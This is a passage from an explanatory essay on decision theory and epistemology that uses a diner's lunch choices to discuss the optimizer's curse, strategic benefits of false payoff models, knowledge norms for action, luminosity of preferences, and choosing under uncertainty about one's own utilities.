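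Smith and Winkler recommend that the agent combine each estimate with her prior beliefs about such options, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose new dishes are worth 5 to Ana on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in her guesses about them have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, she should value each dish halfway between her guess and 5. A dish she guesses at 6.8 then comes down to 5.9. She knows the stew is worth 6, so she should stay with it, leaving aside anything she might learn from tasting the new dish.

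The correction changes Ana's choice because she is surer about the stew than about the new dish. If she were choosing only among new dishes, it would pull all her guesses halfway to 5 without changing their ranking, so she would expect less from her lunch but order the same dish. Similarly, when Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments, correcting the winner's estimated result often gave a better prediction of how it would perform, but the uncorrected averages did best for choosing the winner.

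A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which taking the estimates at face value leads to a loss. There are ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of these is 60. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box labeled 60. But each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins, so that person gets 5 fewer than if they had taken the box labeled 50.

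Another reader objects that it isn't obvious which prior beliefs to use. Ana needs to know how good new dishes tend to be and how far off her guesses usually are, and she could be wrong about both. One answer is to estimate both from a group of similar cases, such as all the dishes that were once new to her. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper published a year after theirs, notes that both papers relied on this method. Ana would still need past cases that resemble the present one.

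A model can be accurate on average and still overrate the policy an agent chooses. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how a search for the policy with the best predicted results can settle on one that the model greatly overrates, even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that has a small average squared error and hardly changes when retrained on fresh data, and proves that the model's predictions for the chosen policy are still too optimistic. These results don't conflict with the 2ε bound, because ε is the largest error on any option, and a model with small errors on average can still have large errors on a few options. The more options an agent searches through, the more likely it is to find one with a large error.

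### When a false model earns more than a true one

In all the cases so far, a false model could at best do no harm. But when other people respond to the agent's model, the agent can do better with a false model than with a true one.

Cara and Dev are the only two mushroom growers in a town. If they bring q₁ and q₂ crates to market, each crate sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂. They have no costs, so Cara earns

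(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

She earns most by bringing (12 − q₂)/2 crates, where q₂ is the number Dev brings, and the same formula holds for Dev with the amounts swapped. Both earn the most they can, given what the other brings, only when each brings 4 crates. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose Cara is wrong about her own payoff. She thinks each crate she sells gives her satisfaction worth 3 on top of the price, but it gives her none. By her model she gets (15 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, so she brings (15 − q₂)/2 crates. Dev knows this and still brings (12 − q₁)/2. Both formulas hold only when Cara brings 6 crates and Dev brings 3. The price falls to 3. Dev earns 9 and Cara earns 18, which is 2 more than she earned when her model was true.

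Cara gains because Dev cuts back. If he had gone on bringing 4 crates, her 6 would have sold for only 2 each and earned her 12. But he can see that she will bring 6 whatever he does, so he brings fewer, and that keeps the price up.

If her mistake is worth t per crate, and Dev knows it, she earns

16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9.

Her earnings are highest when t is 3. When t is 6 she earns 16, the same as if she had been right, and above 6 she earns less. An error in the other direction also hurts her. If she thought each sale cost her 3 in embarrassment, she would bring only 2 crates, Dev would bring 5, and she would earn 10.

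Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that this result extends beyond the mushroom growers to almost every game of a broad class. For almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion in one direction or the other makes the player better off, provided that the others can observe it. If Cara is already bringing the best amount for her, a slight change barely lowers her earnings, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill barely lowers a walker. But Dev's response usually affects her earnings too, and for a small enough distortion in the right direction, the gain from his response outweighs her loss. They conclude that if players with higher earnings multiply or attract imitators, the population won't settle on players who maximize their true payoffs.

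The proof requires choices that can vary by small amounts, such as numbers of crates. It doesn't cover choosing from a short menu of dishes, and in any case Ana's opinion of the stew doesn't change how good it is.

Cara couldn't do equally well with a true model by simply deciding to bring 6 crates. If she knew her payoff and expected Dev to bring 3, she would earn most by bringing 4.5, which would get her 20.25. Dev can work this out, so he wouldn't believe that she was going to bring 6, and he wouldn't cut back to 3. Her mistake makes her plan to bring 6 credible because it removes her reason to bring fewer.

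This depends on Dev's response. Suppose he can't observe what Cara thinks of her payoff and assumes she is an ordinary grower, so he brings 4 crates. If she expects this, she brings (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, the price is 2.5, and she earns 13.75. Her mistake now costs her 2.25. Heifetz and colleagues cite several related models in which players who maximize their true payoffs are evolutionarily stable if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences at all.

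But partial observation can be enough. In one example, Heifetz and colleagues let each player see the other's distortion with some random error, and distorted players still didn't die out. They also note that people who play the same game repeatedly can settle into equilibrium even if they know very little about each other. Dev could look at how much Cara brought last week. If he saw 5.5 crates, he would bring 3.25 the next time, and if she again brought 5.5, she would earn almost 17.9.

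Cara's advantage also shrinks if Dev can use a distorted model too. Rtischev (2012), in *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit*, analyzes the case where both sides choose their distortions in advance and each knows the other's. With these prices, each would choose to overrate a crate by 2.4. Each would then bring 4.8 crates and earn 11.52, compared with 16 if both had true models. Neither would gain by returning to a true model alone, because that would reduce their earnings to 10.24.

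Rtischev also shows that several other distortions lead to the same amounts and earnings. Cara might overestimate demand, underestimate her costs, or really care about selling a lot as well as about money. Dev couldn't tell which by counting the crates she brings. But they differ in whether she is mistaken about her preferences. If she really enjoys each sale, the extra 3 belongs in her true utility, and her model is correct. Heifetz and colleagues measure success by actual payoffs, which for Cara are money. Her false model beats a true one only because money is all she gets out of selling mushrooms.

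Even then, Cara herself doesn't have to be mistaken. Both papers discuss owners who hire someone with different goals to act for them. Cara could keep a true model of her own payoff and give the manager she sends to market a bonus of 3 for each crate sold. If Dev knew about the contract and believed she would stick to it, the manager would bring 6 crates and Dev would bring 3. Sales would again come to 18, but Cara would have to pay the manager out of that.

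## What knowledge adds to a true belief

Cara did better with a false model because Dev responded to it. Nobody responds to Ana's opinion of the curry, so she eats best when her model ranks the curry first. She could be right about that ranking without knowing that it is correct, and it isn't clear that knowing would get her a better lunch.

Plato raised the general problem in his dialogue *Meno*. Socrates imagines a man who has never travelled to Larissa but has a correct opinion about which road goes there. He would guide others there as well as someone who knew the way. In the translation on Perseids, an online library of classical texts, Socrates concludes that right opinion is "just as useful as knowledge". Meno objects that people with knowledge always succeed, while those with right opinion succeed only sometimes. Socrates answers that someone with a right opinion will be right as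 long as he holds it. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion.

Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which, according to legend, ran away unless their owners fastened them. He says true opinions do as much good as knowledge while people hold them, but people tend to lose them. In the translation Haslanger gives in *Text Analysis Presentation*, an assignment for philosophy students, a person ties a true belief down with "an account of the reason why", and it becomes knowledge that lasts. Socrates therefore claims that the traveller is less likely to lose knowledge than true belief on the way, not that knowledge gets him to a better place.

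### A lucky lunch

Suppose Ana's model is correct this time. Years ago she loved a goulash she ate at a wedding. She now misremembers it as a curry just like the one on her lunch menu, so she gives the curry a 9. Her memory for food is usually excellent, so she has good reason to trust it. The 9 is correct, but only because she happens to like this curry exactly as much as she liked the goulash.

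Ana's belief is true and justified, but she is right by luck, so she doesn't know that the curry is her favourite, any more than Dharmottara's travellers knew that they would find water. Ed has the same tastes as Ana, but he has eaten this curry once before and remembers it correctly, so he knows that it is his favourite. They both order it and get 9.

Ana's first mouthful also gives her the evidence she lacked, so from then on she knows too. Any advantage Ed has must therefore show up before she eats the curry, or in some other choice.

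Suppose that, the evening before, Ana's cousin sends her the menu from the wedding, and she sees that the dish was goulash. She no longer has a reason to expect much of the curry, so her estimate falls back to 3 and she orders the stew. She gets 3 fewer units of utility the next day, and perhaps every day after that, because she learned something true. Ed could read the same menu without changing his mind, because his opinion of the curry doesn't depend on what was served at the wedding.

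Or suppose the kitchen runs out of curry and serves goulash instead, which is also worth 9 to her. Ana thinks she has never eaten goulash and guesses it would be worth 3. She orders the stew and loses 3, though she would have ordered the goulash if she had remembered the wedding correctly. Her true belief about the curry rested on a false belief about the wedding, which causes her to choose wrongly when the menu changes.

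Ed's advantage is less certain if they face temptation. A friend tells them both that the curry is overrated, and the queue for stew is shorter. Ed can recall how this curry tasted, which should help him hold out. But good evidence gives him a reason to keep his belief without guaranteeing that he will. If he is timid, the friend may talk him out of something he knows, while a stubborn person may keep a lucky belief for years.

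### Why the burglar keeps looking

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), turns Plato's point into a claim about explanation. A burglar spent all night ransacking a house, though his risk of being caught grew every hour. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he truly believed it would explain the search less well. Suppose he had believed it because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would have been true, but he would probably have left after finding nothing under the bed. An all-night search is therefore more likely if he knew than if he merely had a true belief.

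Magnus and Cohen dispute the claim that knowledge explains action better than belief does. We can instead explain the burglar's search by citing more of his beliefs, such as where he thinks the diamond might be and how far he trusts the person who told him about it. These beliefs predict how long he will search, whether or not he knows anything. Similarly, anyone who knew that Ana's opinion of the curry depended entirely on the wedding could predict that the cousin's message would change her order.

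This is a good reply if we know all the agent's beliefs, but we seldom do. If we are told only that one diner knows which dish she likes best and that another has a true belief about it, we should expect the first diner to keep her choice through more surprises. Even so, Ed would stop ordering the curry if someone convinced him, falsely, that the kitchen had changed the recipe.

### Knowledge as a condition on reasons

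Some philosophers think knowledge matters even to a single choice. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. They add that knowing it is enough if the choice depends on it. A choice depends on a claim if the best option changes with whether the claim is true. Ana's choice of lunch depends on whether the curry is better than the stew, but not on whether Paris is in France.

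Their evidence comes largely from how people criticize one another. In one example, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant that will hold their table for only a limited time. Hannah follows a hunch down a street, and the restaurant isn't there. Sarah can complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know where the restaurant was.

In another example, a man has a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers him a cent for it. He reasons that he will lose and the ticket will get him nothing, so he should take the cent. His belief that he will lose is almost certainly true, but the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley say the reasoning is absurd because he doesn't know he will lose. A theorist who uses only credences explains it differently, by noting that a 1 in 10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents on average.

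They also describe a woman whose husband, Mordechai, goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries. He comes home and complains that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead. Her belief was justified, but he doesn't have to accept that as an excuse.

The principle restricts the reasons a person may act on more than what she may do. Suppose an operation might kill a patient but is worth the risk. A doctor who operates because "the patient won't die" does the right thing for a bad reason. He should operate because the likely benefit outweighs the danger, if he knows that it does. A driver at a fork in the road who doesn't know where the restaurant is can still turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be in that direction.

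Ana can solve her problem the same way. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, she may not use the claim that the curry is her favourite as a reason to order it, because she doesn't know that it is. But she may know that she will probably like it, given her apparent memory and her good record with food, and she can order it for that reason. She gets the same lunch either way, but the difference matters more when she could stake something on her belief. For example, someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, but someone who is sure of rain may cancel the walk.

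### Lucky trains and careful surgeons

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on a claim. Her example against necessity closely resembles Ana's lunch. A woman checks a railway website and plans to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the current timetable with last season's, but both include a 12.20 express. Her belief is justified, but it is true by luck, so she doesn't know there is a 12.20. Brown thinks it was entirely appropriate for her to rely on that belief. If her partner later heard about the hacker, he wouldn't say she had planned badly.

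Hawthorne and Stanley's general reply is that someone who has every reason to think she knows something, but doesn't know it, has broken the norm but has an excuse. Brown answers that this misdescribes the traveller, whose reasoning seems to contain nothing that needs excusing. Mikkel Gerken has called the appeal to excuses ad hoc. Boult (2017), in *Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction*, examines that charge along with more recent attempts to say what an excuse is.

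The example of Ana's lunch supports Brown. Ana used the best evidence she had, ordered the dish that really was best, and harmed nobody, so it's hard to see what she would need to apologize for. Mordechai's complaint is more convincing, but his wife's decision affected a marriage in which he had a stake, so his case may show only that people owe one another more care than they owe themselves when choosing lunch.

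Brown also doubts that ordinary criticism reveals a general norm. Suppose someone serving a stew gives Alison the largest portion and defends the choice by saying that she is training for a marathon. That may be a good defence, but it doesn't follow that only marathon runners may have the largest portion, or that they always should, since Sarah might be pregnant or starving. In the same way, people can defend a choice by citing knowledge even if knowledge isn't always required and isn't always enough.

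Her examples against sufficiency involve people who know something but still shouldn't rely on it. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't, and it seems irrational for her to accept. A surgeon who examined a patient that morning knows which kidney is diseased, but she should still check the notes before removing it.

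A defender of the knowledge norm could say that the surgeon breaches a professional duty, not a norm about knowledge. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, report that Gerken devised a similar case, set in a minefield, to rule out this reply. Ed could provide another such case. He has eaten the curry once and knows that it is his favourite, which is enough for today's order. But if the canteen offered him a year of curry lunches, prepaid with no refunds or substitutions, it would be sensible to eat the curry a few more times before accepting.

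Gerken proposes that how much support a belief needs depends on the circumstances of deliberation. Sometimes a person needs less than knowledge, as in the train case, or more, as in the kidney case. Brown similarly concludes that the standard varies with context.

Hawthorne and Stanley suggest two ways of defending the sufficiency of knowledge. The first is that Liz stops knowing where she was born when so much depends on it. Brown objects that this doesn't help with bets that have low stakes but very uneven odds. For example, Liz should also refuse a bet that would win her a millionth of a millionth of a penny or lose her £3. The second defence is that accepting such a bet would be correct but would reveal a bad habit, because a person who accepts when she knows will also accept when she only seems to know. Brown replies that this is a bad habit only if such mistakes could easily happen,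 in which case Liz probably didn't know in the first place. Crossing the road when it looks clear, for instance, isn't a bad habit, even though it will very occasionally get someone killed.

### When the choice affects what one knows

In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) defends a different version of the idea that Liz's knowledge depends on her situation. He knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at odds of a billion to one. He thinks people lose knowledge when the odds are long, rather than when the stakes are high, and often when checking would be easy. On this view, Ed may know that he likes the curry best when he orders lunch but not when he considers paying for a year of it, although his memory is the same in both cases.

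A natural way to make this precise is the rule that a person knows something only if taking it for granted would leave her preferences among her options unchanged. Weatherson's *Ties* (2024), a chapter of the same book, explains why that rule is incomplete. Suppose a man may choose one of several ten-dollar notes. Each has a 1% chance of being counterfeit, and a genuine note is worth 10 to him and a counterfeit one 0. Every note then has an expected utility of 9.9, so he doesn't care which he chooses. If he takes it for granted that the third note is genuine, that note is worth 10 and the others are still worth 9.9, so he now prefers the third. By the rule, he therefore doesn't know that the third note is genuine, and the same is true of every other note. But if he takes it for granted that they are all genuine, every note is worth 10 and he is again indifferent. So the rule allows him to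 know that all the notes are genuine without knowing it of any one of them.

Weatherson's first repair requires the man to reach the same answer in the same way whether or not he treats all the notes as genuine. He fails this test because he would be indifferent for lack of any risk if he treated them all as genuine, whereas he is actually indifferent because the risks are equal. He therefore no longer knows that all the notes are genuine. This removes the contradiction but still leaves him knowing too little. Under the same requirement, an ordinary shopper choosing a can of chickpeas from a full shelf would not know that most of the cans were safe.

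To avoid this, Weatherson gives up the assumption that a rational person always maximizes expected utility. One can has a slightly faded label and another has a tiny dent, so one of the cans almost certainly has a very slightly higher expected utility than the rest. But identifying it would take more effort than it's worth. A sensible shopper uses a simplified model in which every undamaged can is safe, and takes whichever is convenient. If he ignores the tiny risk, supposing that a particular can is safe doesn't change his choice, so he can know that it is safe. But he shouldn't ignore the risk that eggs are cracked, because he can open the carton and look.

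This seems to start a regress, because working out which risks to ignore also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to spend on that. Weatherson answers that the shopper only has to follow a good procedure, not prove that it is good, just as Friedman's billiard player doesn't have to calculate.

If Weatherson is right, an agent can sensibly use a model that it believes to be false. The shopper knows that some undamaged cans are unsafe, and he is right to choose as if they were all safe. Ana could do the same with her own tastes. If her enjoyment of the stew varied a little from day to day, she could still write down 6 for every day, as long as the variation was too small to be worth tracking.

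Weatherson also remarks that a person should maximize expected utility by her actual utility function even if she doesn't know what it is. On this view, if the 3 Ana gave the curry before trying it was a mistake about her utility function, she should have ordered the curry all along, although she had no evidence that she should. If she was only mistaken about how the curry would taste, ordering the stew was rational. Someone who wants a rule that Ana could follow will find the first result hard to accept.

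### From tea to coffee

A norm requiring people to know their preferences would be easier to accept if they always could. Philosophers call a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, a person is in a position to know that it does. Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, using the example of someone who feels cold at dawn and gradually warms up. The same argument applies to preferences.

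At 8 a.m. Ana clearly prefers tea to coffee, and by noon she clearly prefers coffee. The change is so slow that she can't notice any difference from one second to the next. All morning she thinks carefully about which she prefers. Suppose that preferring tea is luminous, meaning that whenever Ana prefers tea, she is in a position to know that she does.

1. At 8 a.m. she prefers tea.
2. If she prefers tea at any given second, she knows it, because the condition is luminous and she is considering the question.
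3. If she knows at any given second that she prefers tea, she still prefers tea one second later.
4. So if she prefers tea at one second, she prefers it at the next.
5. Repeating this for all 14,400 seconds, she prefers tea at noon, which is false.

The argument depends mainly on the third step. A second later, Ana will be almost exactly as confident that she prefers tea. If she no longer preferred it by then, her confidence would be misplaced in a situation she could hardly tell apart from the earlier one. She would have been right a second before only by a narrow margin, and Williamson holds that knowledge requires a wider one. If we accept this step, we have to give up the second step and conclude that at some point in the morning Ana prefers tea but isn't in a position to know it.

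The Blog of the APA's *Action and Luminosity* (2018) uses the same form of argument against a different claim, that people who act intentionally must know what they are doing. But as Brown points out, the argument gives a reason to expect ignorance only in borderline cases, so it doesn't show that such knowledge is rare. At 8 a.m., for example, Ana may know that she wants tea.

An agent also loses the least by being wrong about borderline cases. Suppose tea is worth 2 more than coffee to Ana at 8 a.m., and the difference shrinks by 1 an hour, reaching zero at 10 a.m. If she can't detect a difference smaller than 0.1, then for the last six minutes before 10 a.m. she prefers tea without being in a position to know it. If she keeps drinking tea for six minutes after 10 a.m., she loses less than 0.1 per cup by not choosing coffee.

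Selim Berker objects in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that the third step assumes that being in a condition is only loosely connected to believing that one is in it. Suppose instead that, for someone who is thinking carefully, preferring tea partly consists in judging that she prefers it. Her preference and her judgment would then end together at 10 a.m. She would never judge falsely that she prefers tea, so her last true judgment wouldn't be close to a false one.

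Amia Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous?* (2015), defends Williamson's argument both with and without such a connection. Even if Ana's judgment ends exactly on time, her confidence doesn't drop suddenly. Just after 10 a.m. she is still nearly as confident that she prefers tea, though not quite confident enough to count as believing it. That confidence is misplaced, and it is so close to her earlier confidence that her earlier belief wasn't secure enough to be knowledge. Srinivasan assumes that people's confidence doesn't distinguish perfectly between very similar situations, so her defence doesn't rule out a creature whose confidence fell sharply at the exact moment its preference changed.

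Berker's objection is stronger for some accounts of preference than for others. If Ana's true utility is how much she will enjoy the drink, her judgment beforehand doesn't help determine it. If her preference is her own overall ranking, reaching a judgment may be part of having that preference.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran builds on this possibility in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starting from an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world rather than examine your own mind. Your answer about the war is also your answer about your belief. Moran calls this transparency, and he extends it to other attitudes that people hold for reasons.

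When asked whether she prefers tea or coffee, Ana might decide on tea by thinking about the taste, the caffeine and her afternoon meeting, rather than by examining her own mind. If she is entitled to treat her preference as hers to settle, she knows what it is because she has just settled it. Williamson treats her as detecting a preference she already has, with slightly limited precision, whereas Moran treats her as forming the preference by deciding.

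Transparency fails when someone's attitudes don't follow her judgment. Moran discusses people in psychoanalysis who learn that they feel betrayed only from evidence, as an observer might, and can't reach the same feeling by thinking about what happened. Likewise, a dieter may conclude that she prefers fruit to cake and then eat cake. Her judgment about which she has more reason to eat hasn't determined which she wants.

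There are also things that nobody can settle by deciding. Moran's account doesn't apply to bare appetites such as hunger, which don't answer to reasons, and how much Ana will enjoy the curry is at least as far outside her control. When she first asked herself whether she preferred stew or curry, she thought about the dishes and concluded that she preferred stew. She came to know her overall ranking this way, but her estimate of the curry stayed at 3. Moran's view explains how she can know what she is set on having for lunch, but someone can know that and still be quite wrong about how much they will like it.

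### A rule, a criticism or an explanation

People couldn't always tell whether they were following a rule to act only on known preferences. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that other rules have the same defect, since even someone told to act on her credences may be unsure exactly what they are. A worse problem is that Ana has to eat something even if she knows nothing about how she would like any of the dishes. In that case, the rule removes her opinions of them from her reasoning but doesn't tell her which to order. She will have to rely on what is likely, which she might as well have done from the start.

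Knowledge works better as a standard for criticism, as long as the standard can vary. If Ed pays for a year of curry after one bowl and then tires of it, his friends can fairly tell him that he didn't know he would like it that much. Weatherson could agree, while Brown and Gerken could say that Ed did know which dish he liked best but needed stronger support for so large a commitment. All three would have wanted Ed to try the curry again before paying, even though they disagree about the word "know".

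Gerken and Petersen also report Davide Fassio's view that knowledge isn't part of the standard at all. Drivers have to stay under the speed limit, and checking the speedometer helps them do so, but it isn't a separate legal requirement. Similarly, Fassio thinks the norm of practical reasoning is to use a claim only if it really is a reason for or against the action, and that good evidence helps people comply. By this standard, Ana complied by luck when she ordered the curry for its taste, just as a driver who never checks the speedometer may happen to stay under the limit.

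Fassio's comparison fits what happened to Ana and Ed better than a rule requiring knowledge does. A driver who never checks her speed does no worse than a careful one on a road where her usual pace happens to be legal, but she is more likely to get a fine when the limit changes. Ana's lucky belief was worth as much as Ed's knowledge on a day when nothing tested it, but 3 less once her cousin had found the wedding menu.

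## Choosing while unsure of one's own preferences

Ana doesn't have to believe her model outright. Since she has never eaten the curry, she can treat its value to her as uncertain, much as she treats tomorrow's weather. Say she has a credence of 1/3 that the curry is worth 9 to her and 2/3 that it is worth 3. She then has two candidate models, which agree about the other dishes.

| Dish | Candidate 1 (credence 1/3) | Candidate 2 (credence 2/3) | Expected value |
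|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Curry | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Soup | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column averages the candidates, weighting each by her credence in it. For the curry, the average is 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 3 = 5. She therefore orders the stew, as she did when she was sure the curry was worth only 3. But it would now take less to change her order. If a friend's recommendation raised her credence in candidate 1 above 1/2, the curry's expected value would rise above 6 and she would switch.

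### Adaptive utility

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed this way of choosing in 1975 and called it adaptive utility. As they note in *Adaptive Utility* (1987), standard decision theory lets an agent revise her probabilities when she gets new information, but not her utilities. Their agent can revise both. She assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown parts of her utility function and chooses the option with the highest average utility. After trying something, she compares what she got out of it with what she expected and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

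They hoped this would also explain choices like those in Allais's puzzle, which fit no single utility function. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops their theory but rejects this explanation, which would work only if people learned something about their own preferences just from being offered the gambles.

Houlding shows that, for a single choice, adaptive utility recommends what standard theory would if the agent were certain of her average utilities. Ana orders as if she were sure that the curry was worth 5. Her uncertainty affects her choice only if she will face the menu again, because what she learns from one lunch could then improve the next.

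An exception arises when the agent's tastes are connected with what she will get. Houlding imagines a cake shop whose owner is good at guessing what each day's customers will like. Suppose the canteen has a similar cook, who always serves curry to people who would love it and stew to everyone else. If Ana lets him choose, she has a 1/3 chance of a curry worth 9 and a 2/3 chance of a stew worth 6, for an average of 7. If she valued the curry at its average of 5, she would value his choice at only 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 6, or about 5.7, and would order the stew herself.

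Kapera doesn't need numerical utilities, since his consumer assigns probabilities to whole preference rankings. Ana, for example, would give probability 1/3 to the ranking curry, stew, soup and 2/3 to the ranking stew, soup, curry. These probabilities depend on her information, and eating one dish can change what she thinks about another. Kapera compares three ways a consumer could guess her own tastes from such probabilities. In a later model of his, the guesses never fully converge to her real preferences.

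### How choices can reveal uncertainty

Ana orders the stew whether or not she is sure about the curry, so an observer can't tell from her order alone whether she is sure. Cooke shows that other choices can reveal this. His commuter, Alice, thinks she would probably like Uber less than the bus, but she isn't certain. If she takes the bus today, she won't learn anything about Uber, so she doesn't mind buying a monthly pass that commits her to the bus tomorrow. If she takes an Uber today, she would rather not buy the pass yet, in case she likes the ride more than the bus.

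Suppose the bus is worth 0.6 to Alice, and Uber is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. After trying Uber, she will stay with it if it is worth 0.7 and go back to the bus if it is worth 0.3, so tomorrow's trip is worth 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.65 on average. With the pass, tomorrow's trip is worth 0.6, so being free to choose adds 0.05 to its average value. If she were certain that Uber was worth 0.5, she would gain nothing by staying free to choose.

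Alice may also seem to change her mind. One morning she takes the bus to work because she expects to start a new job the next day, and she will walk to that one. During the day she learns that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. An observer who assumed that she knew her tastes would have to conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening. Cooke's explanation is that the information from an Uber ride became useful only once she had more commutes ahead of her.

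She might just be bored of the bus. But a bored commuter would take an Uber today even if she had to take the bus tomorrow, whereas someone who wanted information would then have no use for what she learned. Cooke therefore counts Alice as experimenting only if she would choose the bus today whenever tomorrow's transport was already settled, whatever it was. He proves that, in his model, anyone who experiments between two options must think she could turn out to prefer either one. The reverse isn't true, because a person can be unsure and still decide that a trial is not worth what she would give up. But if an observer can offer her alternatives of any known value, there will always be one that she would give up to try an option she is unsure about.

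The observer doesn't always need to see people choose between commitment and freedom. Cooke describes a doctor with two depressed patients who have identical symptoms, one who will return for regular visits and one who probably won't. If the doctor prescribes them different drugs, he may be giving the returning patient one that is less promising but more informative. Houlding describes some evidence from shoppers, a study by Erdem and Keane of the laundry detergents that 3,000 American households bought over three years. A model in which shoppers considered what they could learn from a brand explained the purchases slightly better than one in which they bought whatever seemed best at the time.

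All these methods detect when an agent is unsure of its preferences, but not when it is wrong about them. If Ana is wrongly certain that the curry is worth 3, she will buy a prepaid lunch pass as readily as she would if she were right.

### The problem of scale

Ana's expected values depend on how we scale the candidates. Since rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes, it seems that we may multiply candidate 1 by 10 and leave candidate 2 alone. Candidate 1 then puts stew at 60 and curry at 90, and the expected values become

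stew: 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 6 = 24

curry: 1/3 × 90 + 2/3 × 3 = 32.

Ana should now order the curry, although each candidate utility function still ranks the dishes, and every gamble over them, as it did before. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) raises this problem for computer programs that decide for a user without knowing the user's exact utility function.

Comparing the averages means weighing what Ana would gain from the curry if candidate 1 is true against what she would lose if candidate 2 is true. In the original table, both amounts are 3, and the loss is twice as likely. Multiplying candidate 1 by 10 raises the gain to 30, though any multiplier above 2 would change her order. Adding a constant to one candidate would make no difference, because it would raise every dish's average by the same amount.

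In Ana's case, the dishes she already knows can supply a common scale. If utility measures enjoyment, the stew is worth 6 to her on both candidates, because she enjoys it just as much whether or not she would like the curry. But if utility only represents her ranking of dishes and gambles, it doesn't measure an amount of enjoyment that we could hold constant. We would also have to assume that the gap between stew and soup matters equally to her on both candidates.

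Boutilier's solution requires every candidate utility function to rank the same option best and the same option worst, and it gives those two options the same values in every candidate. Cooke makes a similar assumption, which he illustrates with a renter who is unsure how to weigh size against rent and considers two formulas equally likely.

| Apartment | Size and monthly rent | First formula | Second formula | Average |
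|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 sq. ft, $900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 500 sq. ft, $900 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C | 900 sq. ft, $2,500 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If A is unavailable, she should rent B, leaving aside anything she might learn by living in C. Multiplying the second formula by 10 would put C ahead of B, but it would also make A worth 1 on the first formula and 10 on the second, which Boutilier's condition rules out.

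Houlding objects that the condition is too strong, because people are often unsure which option is best. Ana's menu doesn't satisfy it, since the curry is the best dish on candidate 1 and the worst on candidate 2. Even when the candidates agree about the best and worst options, the gap between them might matter more on one candidate than on another, since a person could be unsure whether she cares much about food at all.

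Houlding instead has the agent compare combinations of an option and a taste. For Ana, the best combination is eating the curry and loving it, and the worst is eating it and not liking it. She asks herself what chance of getting the best combination, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as eating the stew. She answers once assuming she loves curry and once assuming she doesn't. If she says 50% both times, the original table is right, because 6 is halfway between 3 and 9. To justify multiplying candidate 1 by 10, she would have to say about 66% if she loves curry and 3% if she doesn't. Such different answers would be odd, because she enjoys the stew equally either way.

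Nobody could offer Ana these gambles, because she can't choose whether to be a curry lover. Houlding admits that the comparisons are difficult, and for some people they may have no answer. Someone might be unsure whether she cares more about writing a novel or earning money. She would have to compare how much a finished novel matters if she cares more about writing with how much a salary matters if she cares more about money. Unlike Ana, who has the stew, she has no option whose value is the same under both candidates. If she can't make the comparison, the average depends on arbitrarily chosen units.

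She can still choose safely if one option is best on every candidate. Otherwise, she could use probabilities over rankings, as in Kapera's theory. For Ana, the chance that she prefers curry to stew is 1/3 however we scale the candidates. If she took whichever option she more probably prefers, she would again choose the stew, but this rule ignores how strongly she might prefer the curry.

This rule can also lead in a circle. Suppose Ana is choosing among three new dishes, and gives each of these rankings a probability of 1/3:

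- dal, laksa, ramen
- laksa, ramen, dal
- ramen, dal, laksa

There is a 2/3 chance that she prefers dal to laksa, a 2/3 chance that she prefers laksa to ramen, and a 2/3 chance that she prefers ramen to dal. Each ranking she might have is transitive, but the rule gives her preferences that form a cycle.

### Experiences too new to value

L. A. Paul argues that an agent sometimes can't do the averaging at all. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, introduces her argument with the examples of deciding whether to try Vegemite, which he has never eaten, and whether to adopt a child, when he has none. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative because they teach a person something about what they are like that she couldn't have learned any other way. Expected utility theory needs a utility for every outcome. If the value of being a parent depends partly on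 what it is like, someone who has never been one can't supply that utility. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, calls the result a "hole" in the model that person would normally use to decide.

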